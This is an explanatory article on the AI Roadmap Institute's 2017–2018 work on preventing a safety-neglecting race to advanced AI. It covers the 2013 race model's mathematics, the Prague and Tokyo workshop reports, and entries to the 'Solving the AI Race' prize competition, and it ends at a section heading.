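# The AI Roadmap Institute on avoiding a race to advanced AI

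## The Institute and the race argument it started from, 2013 to early 2017

The AI Roadmap Institute was a small organisation that GoodAI, an artificial intelligence company in Prague, set up in 2016 to collect and compare plans for building human-level AI. In 2017 and 2018 the Institute and the company worked on the narrower problem of how to keep developers competing to build such a system from neglecting its safety. They took the core of their argument from a short 2013 mathematical model.

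Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at human level or above. An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be first to build or deploy advanced AI. The worry is that a large first-mover advantage, the gain from building a technology first, tempts developers to cut corners by skipping or shortening safety work to move faster than rivals. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, the Institute's first report on the subject, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) expected this advantage to be decisive for AGI, because the first system's capabilities would grow exponentially and other developers would struggle to catch up. Much of what follows depends on this premise.

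### GoodAI and its Institute

Marek Rosa, a video game developer who had made his name with Keen Software House, the studio behind Space Engineers, started GoodAI in January 2014 with $10 million of his own money. In *GoodAI One Year Later*, posted on 1 August 2016, Rosa (2016) described the company's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. He was still only "entertaining the idea" of an independent institute to study roadmaps, which are diagrams or texts that set out possible paths to a future state, with the actors and decisions along the way. He had in mind both research and development roadmaps, on how to reach general AI, and "safety/futuristic" ones, on how to keep humanity safe and on the years after general AI arrives.

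The Institute formally launched in December 2016, almost certainly on the 9th, at a workshop on machine intelligence during the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona. GoodAI's own list of events dates the workshop to 8 December. But Rosa (2016), in *December 5*, a post announcing the trip, put it on Friday 9 December, and the start time in NeurIPS's *Machine Intelligence @ NIPS* listing, 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 8th, was the morning of the 9th in Spain. Rosa had already described the Institute as a new initiative in an abstract for Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy Conference 2016 / TRANSOR 2016*, which ran from 17 to 21 October.

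The Institute's original stated purpose was to speed up the search for general AI, and races were not part of the plan. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, their position paper for the conference, Rosa and Feyereisl complained that AI researchers worked in narrow specialities and lost sight of the whole. The Institute would translate the roadmaps of different groups into a common vocabulary, show where they branched and converged, and point out stages that still needed research. As a sample, they compared GoodAI's "School for AI", a training environment where an agent learns in a visual world, with CommAI-env, where the agent receives only messages from a teacher. They judged the two complementary.

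The Institute had its own remit but hardly any staff of its own. Afanasjeva and colleagues called it independent and, in the same sentence, founded by GoodAI. Rosa (2017), in *AI Race Avoidance*, called it a "partner organization". The staff list that GoodAI published has seven people under the company's name, with Rosa as founder and Jan Feyereisl, a GoodAI scientist, as executive director. Outside academics such as José Hernández-Orallo and Roman Yampolskiy appear as collaborators and advisers.

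Its position was also awkward because GoodAI was itself a contestant in the race. The motto on GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page begins "Accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence", and in a race "accelerating" and "safe" conflict. In May 2017, the month of its first workshop on avoiding a race, the Institute's calendar also had a talk in Berlin titled "How to get to general AI fast?" In their 2017 report on a later workshop in Tokyo, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership listed motives that can feed a race, including developing transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society drastically) "as fast as possible to help humanity". That is GoodAI's mission almost word for word. None of this makes the concern insincere, and by August 2016 GoodAI had a safety team whose tasks included building an alliance of researchers committed to safe development. But a developer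 that asks all developers to hold back stands to gain if its rivals comply.

### The 2013 model

The first work cited in both of the Institute's workshop reports is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI. The project succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

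A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's safe success compared with its own. A team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

The maximum capability μ also matters. Dropping every precaution can add at most one point to a score. That makes little difference when μ is large, because skill then determines the winner, but it decides the race when μ is close to zero.

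Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To win, the second team has to make up the gap out of its own precautions, so its safety level must fall below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is that safety level, just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e when that happens, which is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains by undercutting when

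s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore does best with a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, because a higher level would encourage the second team to undercut it and a lower one would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but justify it in one sentence instead of using algebra.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same gap and enmity 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. When the leader's safety is 0.6, standing aside is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the second team and undercutting is worth slightly less, so it stands aside. At 0.8, standing aside would be worth 0.4 and undercutting almost 0.5, so the second team would undercut. The leader can be completely safe only when the gap is at least as large as the enmity between the teams.

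Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached the same expression as a special case of a more general model. They also worked out that the second team's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example with enmity 0.5, that is 0.3, which makes the two teams' scores equal. The second team loses, but because it is so close behind, it keeps the leader from taking more care.

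### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues analysed three conditions. In one, each team knows every team's capability. Under private information, each team knows only its own, and under no information, teams do not know even their own. They thought the no-information condition was close to the real state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it.

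A team with no information weighs average outcomes. Reducing its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The reduction also adds risk in the one race out of n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), up to the same cap, so stronger teams take more care.

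Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

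Lower enmity and a greater role for skill both reduce the risk in every condition. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except under private information when skill matters a great deal. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble in that condition and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than between two.

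Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest condition throughout Armstrong and colleagues' model. Moving from private to public information can increase or reduce the danger, as the third row of the table shows. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be the safer of the two when enmity is low and skill counts for little. But they overstate the effect of information in the abstract, where they write that the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

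Emery-Xu and colleagues narrowed the claim further. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but they add luck through a parameter called decisiveness. When it is zero, chance alone picks the winner, and as it grows, smaller leads are enough to win. Public information leads rivals to take more precautions if they discover that they are far apart, and fewer if they discover that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads decide the race. Their historical cases are illustrations picked to fit the model, though one is apt. The United States gave its satellite programme little urgency until Sputnik revealed Soviet progress in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later.

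This matters for the Institute because openness was a large part of its answer to the race. Afanasjeva and colleagues called transparency essential. They also warned, citing the 2013 paper, that some seemingly intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because they rest on assumptions that Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity. The first is that the race has a single decisive winner, so nobody comes second with a useful product and a loser's carelessness harms no one. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. This made the race in their model more dangerous, because each side then bears only part of the responsibility for safety.

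The second assumption is that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Safety never helps a team in the model, which has no customers to lose or regulators to satisfy. In an interview for *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), John Havens of the engineering association IEEE argued instead that a developer that skips safety standards also gives up the chance of a better and more trusted product. To the extent that he is right, the pressure to neglect safety is weaker than the formulas imply.

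Third, each team chooses only once, so it cannot slow down after a near miss, watch what a rival does or retaliate against one that breaks a promise. Later models add repeated choices. Armstrong and colleagues listed some refinements themselves, including levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams and uncertainty about how safe a project is. Leaving out that uncertainty is a serious omission because real developers, unlike teams in the model, have no way to know exactly how much risk they are running.

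The model's explanation of how teams become trapped still holds. No team wants a disaster or misjudges the danger, but each runs the risk because it would be worse off if it alone took more care. Based on the model's parameters, Armstrong and colleagues proposed building trust between groups, sharing technology, merging teams and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also raised the possibility of agreements to move away from the equilibrium altogether.

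### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 a large group of AI researchers endorsed something like the last of those proposals, though only as a norm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January. The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes all three researchers behind the race model, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI. The conference schedule also lists a talk by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The organisers had drafted a list of principles from existing reports and revised it after surveying the attendees, and small groups reworked it at the meeting. According to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 final principles.

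The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A separate principle, the eighteenth, opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

The principle has no enforcement mechanism. No one checks compliance, and a team that signs and then cuts corners faces no penalty. In the 2013 model, it would change no payoffs unless signing made teams trust one another more and so lowered enmity. The people Conn interviewed about the principle that August saw the difficulty. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought cooperation would be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted a shared research culture first, and doubted that a field drawn from so many disciplines had one. Joshua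 Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, called corner-cutting selfish and said it makes sense only to someone who expects to get a disproportionate share of the benefits of racing, which is close to what enmity measures.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh connects the model, the conference and the Institute. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thanked him for helpful discussions. He attended Asilomar as executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Afterwards, CSER (2017) quoted him welcoming the principles and hoping that more partners would join the conversation. In May he was in Prague for the Institute's first workshop on the race.

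## The Prague and Tokyo workshops and their reports, 2017

The Institute held its first workshop on the race at GoodAI's office in Prague in late May 2017. Afanasjeva and colleagues date it to Monday 29 May, while GoodAI's *Events* page gives the day before. The Monday is more likely. Six people took part, and all of them signed the report. Four worked for GoodAI or the Institute, and the others were Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Holec of Masaryk University in Brno. GoodAI announced the report by Afanasjeva and colleagues on its site on 6 September and published the full text there on 2 November.

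They asked how to keep general AI research from turning into a race "between researchers, developers and companies" in which safety gives way to faster deployment. They called the workshop "step 0", and much of the report is about how to frame the problem.

### Two ways to draw a race

Roadmaps were the Institute's speciality, and the group worked with two kinds. For the years before anyone has AGI, it used a timeline, read from top to bottom. Each stop is a state of affairs, surrounded by the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most. The other kind is a branching diagram. Each node is a state of the world, and each link is a decision by a company, a government, a rogue actor or another main player. Traffic-light colours mark the outcomes. GoodAI had drawn the example of this kind before the workshop, and it starts when a hypothetical company, C1, has the first AGI.

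A branching diagram can show that a disaster depends on somebody's choice, whereas a timeline shows only one sequence of events. This makes the diagram closer to how Armstrong and colleagues treated the problem in their 2013 model. But the method as the group described it doesn't include payoffs, so it can't explain why an actor would take a bad branch when a better one is available.

People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it in a century will also draw different roadmaps. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities instead of a single date. They asked what a roadmap would look like if there were a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. If the probability is spread evenly over each period, it is about 1.7% a year for the first 15 years and 0.2% a year afterwards. A planner would have good reason to concentrate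 on that first period, even though AGI would probably arrive later.

Differing expectations can also wear down trust. The group compared this to the boy who cried wolf. If people announce that AGI is near and it does not come, the ties between developers, safety researchers and investors weaken. Those who no longer expect AGI soon may then misjudge the risk that a rogue actor deploys an unsafe system. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for the Institute, because anyone who wants precautions in place before AGI exists has to warn people before there is proof.

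The group proposed working on problems that matter whenever AGI arrives. Making AI systems interpretable, so that people can follow how they reach a result, and keeping them free of bias were practical concerns in 2017 and would still matter for AGI. This is one of the report's better ideas, because someone who expects AGI in ten years and someone who expects it in two hundred can work on these problems together without either changing their mind. However, it does not address the temptation to cut corners as AGI gets close, which is the problem the workshop was about.

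The group proposed drawing the same race as different actors would see it, to uncover risks not visible from a single viewpoint. When they worked through the dilemmas of individual actors, they often concluded that cooperation would spread safety measures and ease the race. This is weak evidence of what a rival firm or a ministry would choose, because all the viewpoints came from six people, most of them from one company and its institute.

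### Cooperation in small steps

Afanasjeva and colleagues wanted developers to begin with low-stakes cooperation, such as developing talent together or having safety researchers work with industry, and build trust from there. Alliances would be open to newcomers, who would join gradually, starting with the issues that matter least to competition. The group expected closer ties to help information pass upwards, eventually reaching regulators.

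Small steps work when there is always a next step, because the threat of losing future cooperation deters partners from cheating. But the same six people expected the first AGI to give its owner a decisive lead. In that case the last step is worth more than all the earlier ones together, and nobody can punish cheating on it. A company would learn little from years of exchanging researchers about what its partner will do in the final months.

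Developing talent together may not be low-stakes either. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, counts the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread between AI developers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest better places to start, although they write mainly about states. They judged research on verification and the writing of shared protocols to be less risky than joint work on infrastructure or on testing models. Verification research develops ways to check claims such as how much computing power a developer used to train a system, and a shared protocol might be a common standard for reporting incidents. A rival learns little from either that would help it build a stronger system.

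The most original proposal from Prague is the "AI safety helpline", which would give anyone free, anonymous help with safety. People wouldn't have to reveal what they are working on, so they could ask for help without fear of losing a competitive edge.

The 2013 model gives a reason to favor this idea. Suppose good advice halves the speed a team gives up for safety, so its score is its capability minus half its safety level. Doubling every score does not change the winner, but makes each score twice the capability minus the full safety level. The race is therefore equivalent to one with twice the maximum capability μ. With two teams, enmity 1 and an initial μ of 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to zero if teams have no information, from 67% to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

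There is also a precedent from the early 1960s, when, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

AI safety methods can be harder to separate from the systems they protect. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its performance and its safety. If callers to a helpline were anonymous, its staff could not tell a careful start-up from a rogue actor, and they could give only general advice to a caller who would not describe the system. Bostrom thought that an adequate way to control an advanced AI might depend on the details of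 that AI, in which case general advice would not be enough for the most dangerous systems.

### What to share and what to keep back

The Prague group's enthusiasm for transparency, which they hoped would also make excessive regulation less likely, sits awkwardly with the 2013 finding about information. Nor did they say which forms of cooperation might reduce safety. Both workshop reports cite Bostrom, who goes a good way towards an answer by treating openness as several different things. His distinctions also fit the parameters of the 2013 model, which he helped to write:

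| What developers share | Bostrom's judgement | Effect in the 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good, if not too much else leaks out with them | Makes safety cheaper, which lowers the risk |
| Code and algorithms | Spreads the benefits but tightens the race | Narrows the leader's gap, which lowers its safety level |
| Capabilities | Mixed | Raises or lowers the risk, depending on enmity and on how much skill counts |
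| Goals and plans | Generally welcome | Lowers enmity if rivals like what they learn |

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a case in which the safety work takes another six months after the AI is ready. A developer with a year's lead could finish that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place, perhaps to someone less careful. He adds that early openness may do less harm if advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. However, a developer that can still stop sharing later has not credibly committed itself to sharing anything.

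Emery-Xu and colleagues narrowed the case against openness about capabilities, but it has other weaknesses too. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness. It models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual pause more attractive.

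Teams in the 2013 model choose only once and have no mutual restraint to protect. Disclosing capabilities therefore looks most useful among developers who are already restraining themselves and can respond if a rival stops holding back. The Prague group's general call for transparency should have included that condition. By November, Rosa was listing the right level of transparency as an open question.

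### Tokyo and the turn to managing the race

The second workshop, on 13 October 2017, was larger and more international. Fourteen people met at the Tokyo office of Araya, a company that helped GoodAI organise the event. They included Jaan Tallinn of CSER and the Future of Life Institute, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Danit Gal of Peking University and Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Dwango AI Laboratory. *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (Rosa, 2017) announced the results on 4 December. In the full report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that the military and big companies would be involved in the race because they are key stakeholders. No army or company then leading AI research had sent anyone to the workshop.

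The Tokyo group added governments to the possible contestants and raised a second worry, that only a select few would enjoy the benefits of transformative AI. The two worries can conflict, because a single careful developer with a long lead would be good for safety but might leave everyone else with a smaller share of the benefits. Bostrom had found the same conflict in open code, which makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits but leaves the leader less time for safety.

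Participants questioned the aim of avoiding a race at all. They argued that competition is natural, focuses people and brings out the best solutions, while a compromise that everybody accepts may be too diluted to have any effect. Rosa and colleagues concluded that managing or guiding the race was perhaps better, and they planned to rename the prize competition they were preparing. This is more realistic than expecting developers, including GoodAI, to stop competing. But Rosa and colleagues left open whether a regulator or the developers themselves should manage the race.

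How much there is to manage depends on the kind of race. In a winner-takes-all race, one actor ends up with a monopoly on AGI and a lead of years. Rosa and colleagues compared this with Great Britain, which in 1900 had 40 million people and an empire with about a quarter of the world's land and population. The comparison is weak because Britain had strong rivals throughout. In a co-evolutionary race, many developers at a similar level advance step by step, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. This gives rivals time to respond to one another and leaves more of them with some of the gains, but it also keeps them close together, which drives teams to cut corners in the 2013 model.

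They then set out three paths that AI itself might take:

- Transformative AGI changes society swiftly and dramatically, and probably brings a winner-takes-all race.
- "Swiss Army Knife" AGI is a collection of expert components, possibly under different owners, and probably brings a co-evolutionary race.
- On the narrow path, companies compete to build the most powerful specialised systems, and progress does not mean that AGI is any closer.

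The link between the Swiss Army Knife and a balance of power is loose, because a single company could own the whole knife. Still, the three paths mark a change from Prague, where the group had assumed that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage. The Tokyo workshop treated this as one of several possibilities.

### The assumptions of 2017

Rosa and colleagues also listed what they assumed about the race and set counter-assumptions against each point:

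| Assumption | Counter-assumptions |
|---|---|
| The race in 2017 is for gradually better narrow AI, with a scramble for talent | It is already a race for AGI, either incremental or self-improving; or there are several races for different kinds of narrow AI |
| At some point, "possibly 15 years" away, a widely recognised winner-takes-all race for self-improving AGI begins | The race stays incremental; or the winner takes only certain capabilities; or limited resources rule out an overwhelming win |
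| AGI needs a large, well-funded project | Small groups may find the key insights, alone or by building on the work of bigger ones |
| AGI needs large datasets | It could learn from a few examples, as people do |
| Limits on money and political influence will keep AGI and its makers under control | AGI could make money on the stock market |
| Self-improvement brings linear or diminishing returns | Past a certain point it speeds up and sets off an "intelligence explosion" |
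| Research talent is the main bottleneck | Funding, infrastructure, computing power and government involvement may be bottlenecks too |
| AGI will be a single agent | It will be a combination of narrow modules, or a still wider set of technologies |

Fifteen years after the workshop is 2032. Rosa and colleagues attached no probabilities to any of this, although the Prague group had recommended them, so readers cannot tell how confident they were.

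The pairs about project size and returns to self-improvement matter more than the rest. If AGI takes a huge project, an alliance of a few companies and states could include every serious contestant, but if a small group can build it, even an alliance of every known contestant could lose to an unknown one. The returns to self-improvement affect whether a lead is decisive, because rivals have a much better chance of catching up with a leader whose progress is slowing.

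### Fear and regulation

Rosa and colleagues believed that people were, for the moment, a greater risk than AI, and that fearmongering in the media would damage discussion and could lead to overregulation. They argued that fear makes people act against an immediate threat, but that a more positive approach may motivate them better in the long term. They based this on behavioural psychology but cited no study.

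They objected that developers may ignore strict rules they find unacceptable and risk the penalty, much as total bans on alcohol or gambling may drive both underground. They accepted that well-designed regulation can reduce the worst effects. The comparison with alcohol works only if developers can build AGI as discreetly as people can distil spirits, which is close to the small-group counter-assumption. Regulators would find a large project with extensive infrastructure much more easily. Unlike a voluntary alliance, regulation can also bind all the rivals at once, in which case none of them loses ground by complying.

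### Trust, second place and the missing incentives

Rosa and colleagues considered predictability an important part of the trust an alliance needs. Developers who are open about their values and goals and act consistently have a better chance of forming lasting alliances. But it matters what a developer is predictable about. Rivals can safely overtake a developer that will hold back whatever happens, but they have a reason to hold back too if it will do so only as long as they do.

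Their best idea about motives is that coming second, or not winning at all, needs to be acceptable. Even a developer who expects to win may end up second, so rules that protect the loser are a kind of insurance. In the 2013 model, this means lowering enmity, and a small change to the model shows how much sharing that would require.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by 0.3. They care only about a prize worth 1, which exists only if the winner's AI succeeds. Without sharing, the leader's safety level is 0.3. Now suppose that the winner must hand a share t of the prize to the loser, and that the leader takes every precaution. The second team can stand aside and receive t. Or it can win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.7, and keep 1 − t if nothing goes wrong. Standing aside is at least as good when

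t ≥ 0.7(1 − t),

that is, when t is about 0.41 or more. A promise of roughly two-fifths of the prize would therefore let the leader be completely safe. With an equal split, undercutting would not pay however small the gap.

Enforcement is difficult because the winner of a winner-takes-all race has a lead that its rivals cannot close, and they may be unable to make it pay. Bostrom had suggested several ways to align developers' interests beforehand, including cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration and a trusted neutral party to monitor progress. Cross-holdings are the most secure of these because rivals own their shares before the race ends, but they still depend on the winner continuing to obey the law.

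Rosa and colleagues proposed judging the rules with a version of the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Developers should assume that they will not be first, or will not be involved at all, and ask what rules they would then want. This is stricter than Rawls's version, in which people do not know their position. It is a sound way to draft rules but a weak motive for accepting them, since a developer who knows it is ahead has no reason to pretend otherwise. This is an argument for settling the rules early, while nobody knows who will lead.

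Neither report names many other incentives. Afanasjeva and colleagues named free safety advice and an easy way into an alliance. They also relied on self-preservation, reasoning that any sensible developer would want to keep its AI from harming its creator and humanity, and that even a malicious developer would presumably not want to harm itself. However, self-preservation does not stop the teams in the 2013 model from cutting corners on safety.

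The reports contain only questions about the incentives that avoiding a race would mostly depend on. The Prague group wanted an incentive robust enough to push even unknown actors towards AI that is beneficial, or at least controllable. In Tokyo, Rosa and colleagues asked why anyone would enter an alliance and stay in it, what would make the winner keep earlier agreements or share the benefits, and how to guarantee safety if some actors refuse to cooperate. The participants had discussed the stakeholders' motives, means of influence and possible reasons to cooperate, but the report gives only the questions from that exercise. Rosa and colleagues left the answers to entrants in the prize competition, which they planned to open in January 2018.

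## The prize competition, the scenario roadmap and other race research, 2018

On 18 January 2018, GoodAI opened a public prize competition on the questions left over from Tokyo, which the Institute had helped to define. Rosa and colleagues had announced the competition as "Race Avoidance", but it ran as "Solving the AI Race", in keeping with the Tokyo group's doubts about avoiding a race at all. It was the second round of the General AI Challenge, a series of contests for which GoodAI planned $5 million in prizes, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Denkenberger Wins Top Prize in AI Challenge*. The race round paid out $15,000.

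### The competition and its winners

Entrants had to address the two worries raised in Tokyo: that developers would neglect safety in the rush to use the technology, and that only a few people would share its benefits. Entries could be a finished policy, a roadmap, a framework for analysis or a better way to approach the problem. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the round drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions by the 18 May deadline.

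GoodAI's staff read every entry and passed an anonymous shortlist to five judges. GoodAI named the judges as Rosa, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Danit Gal of Keio University and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the start-up investor Zeroth.ai. Three of them already had ties to the project. Rosa had founded GoodAI, the Institute listed Yampolskiy among its outside academics, and Gal had been at the Tokyo workshop.

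The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points for impact, feasibility, acceptance by the actors involved, integrity and novelty. Two of these criteria could count against useful proposals. Integrity meant that a solution should ideally not disadvantage any actor, but a rule with penalties disadvantages whoever breaks it. Entries also earned points for novelty, though a measure that has worked in another industry might be more useful than a new one.

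Kesavan Athimoolam, Ehrik Aldana, and the team of Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger each won a top prize of $3,000. David Klimek, Gordon Worley, and the team of Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho each won a runner-up prize of $2,000. GoodAI's results page also lists Klimek among the top winners, with Denkenberger's biography under his name. Counting that listing would bring the total to seven prizes and $18,000, but Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced three prizes of each kind, and Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, listed Klimek only as a runner-up.

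The winners had varied backgrounds. Athimoolam was a freelancer working on brain-inspired AGI who did not believe deep learning would lead to AGI. Klimek, a business consultant, offered a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. Stuttard, a screenwriter, and Slabukho, a student of science fiction writing, proposed a guild of AI engineers.

*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Many safety proposals are not global. An alliance of careful developers, for example, is not enough if somebody outside it can build a dangerous system. The paper sorts global solutions by how many advanced AIs would exist: none, because of a ban or a shortage of something essential such as chips; one, which stops the others; or many,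 which police one another. A last group of ideas makes humans part of the AI.

The plan for a single AI shows how a safety measure can make a race worse. A developer years ahead of its rivals would have extra time to work on safety, and Turchin and Denkenberger thought Google might be one or two years ahead. But if the leader's AI is meant to prevent all others, rivals have reason to fear it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green warned in an expanded version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), that a rival might even launch a nuclear strike to stop such a project. They also listed ways to make a race safer, including reducing enmity and weakening the belief that the winner takes everything. For some of the most important, such as "changing the number of participants" and "increasing or decreasing" openness, they did not say which change would make a race safer.

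### Aldana and the choice of game

Aldana asked when two states, in practice the United States and China, would join a regime that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards for AI. Each can cooperate by keeping to the regime or defect by pursuing AI outside it. What they do depends on how they rank the four possible outcomes, and Aldana matched the rankings to four standard games. In this table, 4 is a state's favourite outcome and 1 its least favourite:

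| Game | Both cooperate | Only the rival defects | Only this state defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by defecting no matter what its rival does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In Deadlock, both prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so neither gains from an agreement to cooperate. In Chicken, joint defection is the worst outcome, and each state hopes the other will give way. In a Stag Hunt, each state wants to cooperate as long as it trusts its rival to do the same.

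Aldana then built the payoffs from each state's beliefs about the benefits and harms of AI. Three quantities describe them: c, the net value of the joint regime to a state; g, the net value of its own separate programme; and r, the harm it expects from its rival's separate programme. A state gets c if both cooperate, c − r if only its rival defects, and g − r if both defect. If it alone defects, it gets c + g, because it keeps its share of the regime and adds its own programme.

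Aldana's example of Deadlock sets the benefit of AI at 13 and the harm at 7. The joint regime has a 75% chance of producing beneficial AI, which the states share equally, and a 25% chance of producing harmful AI. Each state's payoff from cooperating, c, is therefore 0.75 × 13 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 7 = 3.125. A separate programme has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of harm, so g is 7 and r is 2.1. Joint defection is worth 4.9 to each state, more than cooperating.

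The same algebra gives a general rule, which Aldana did not draw out. As long as the regime is worth something to both states (c is positive), the game depends on how valuable a separate programme is:

- If g is below zero, each state cooperates whatever its rival does.
- If g is between zero and c, the game is Chicken.
- If g is between c and c + r, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If g is above c + r, it is Deadlock.

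The Stag Hunt is missing, although Aldana considered it the most desirable game. With these payoffs, a Stag Hunt can arise only when a state expects even the joint regime to do it more harm than good. In Aldana's own numerical example of a Stag Hunt, each state does best to cooperate even if the other defects, so trust plays no part and the game is not a Stag Hunt.

The cause is that Aldana left the first-mover advantage out of the payoffs, despite calling it decisive, so a state in the model loses nothing when its rival gets beneficial AI first. If a state that holds back while its rival races suffers a large enough loss, a Stag Hunt becomes possible even when the regime is worth joining.

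Despite these problems, Aldana is right about the broader point that a remedy that suits one game can be useless in another. Inspectors don't help in Deadlock, but they do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both states want an agreement and each would cheat on it. For a Stag Hunt, Aldana recommended early negotiation and public gestures by national leaders to show peaceful intent.

Another option is to change the game by convincing the public or political elites that AI could be catastrophic. If both states in the Deadlock example come to see the harm as 13 instead of 7, joint cooperation is worth 1.6 to each and joint defection 1.3. They are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both would benefit from an agreement but each would still gain by breaking it. Persuading people in this way is also close to the fearmongering that the Tokyo group had warned against.

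Aldana acknowledged that a third power could undermine the analysis and that states can hardly quantify their own beliefs. The theory also covers only a single decision, whereas states developing AI would face the choice repeatedly.

### Worley and self-regulation

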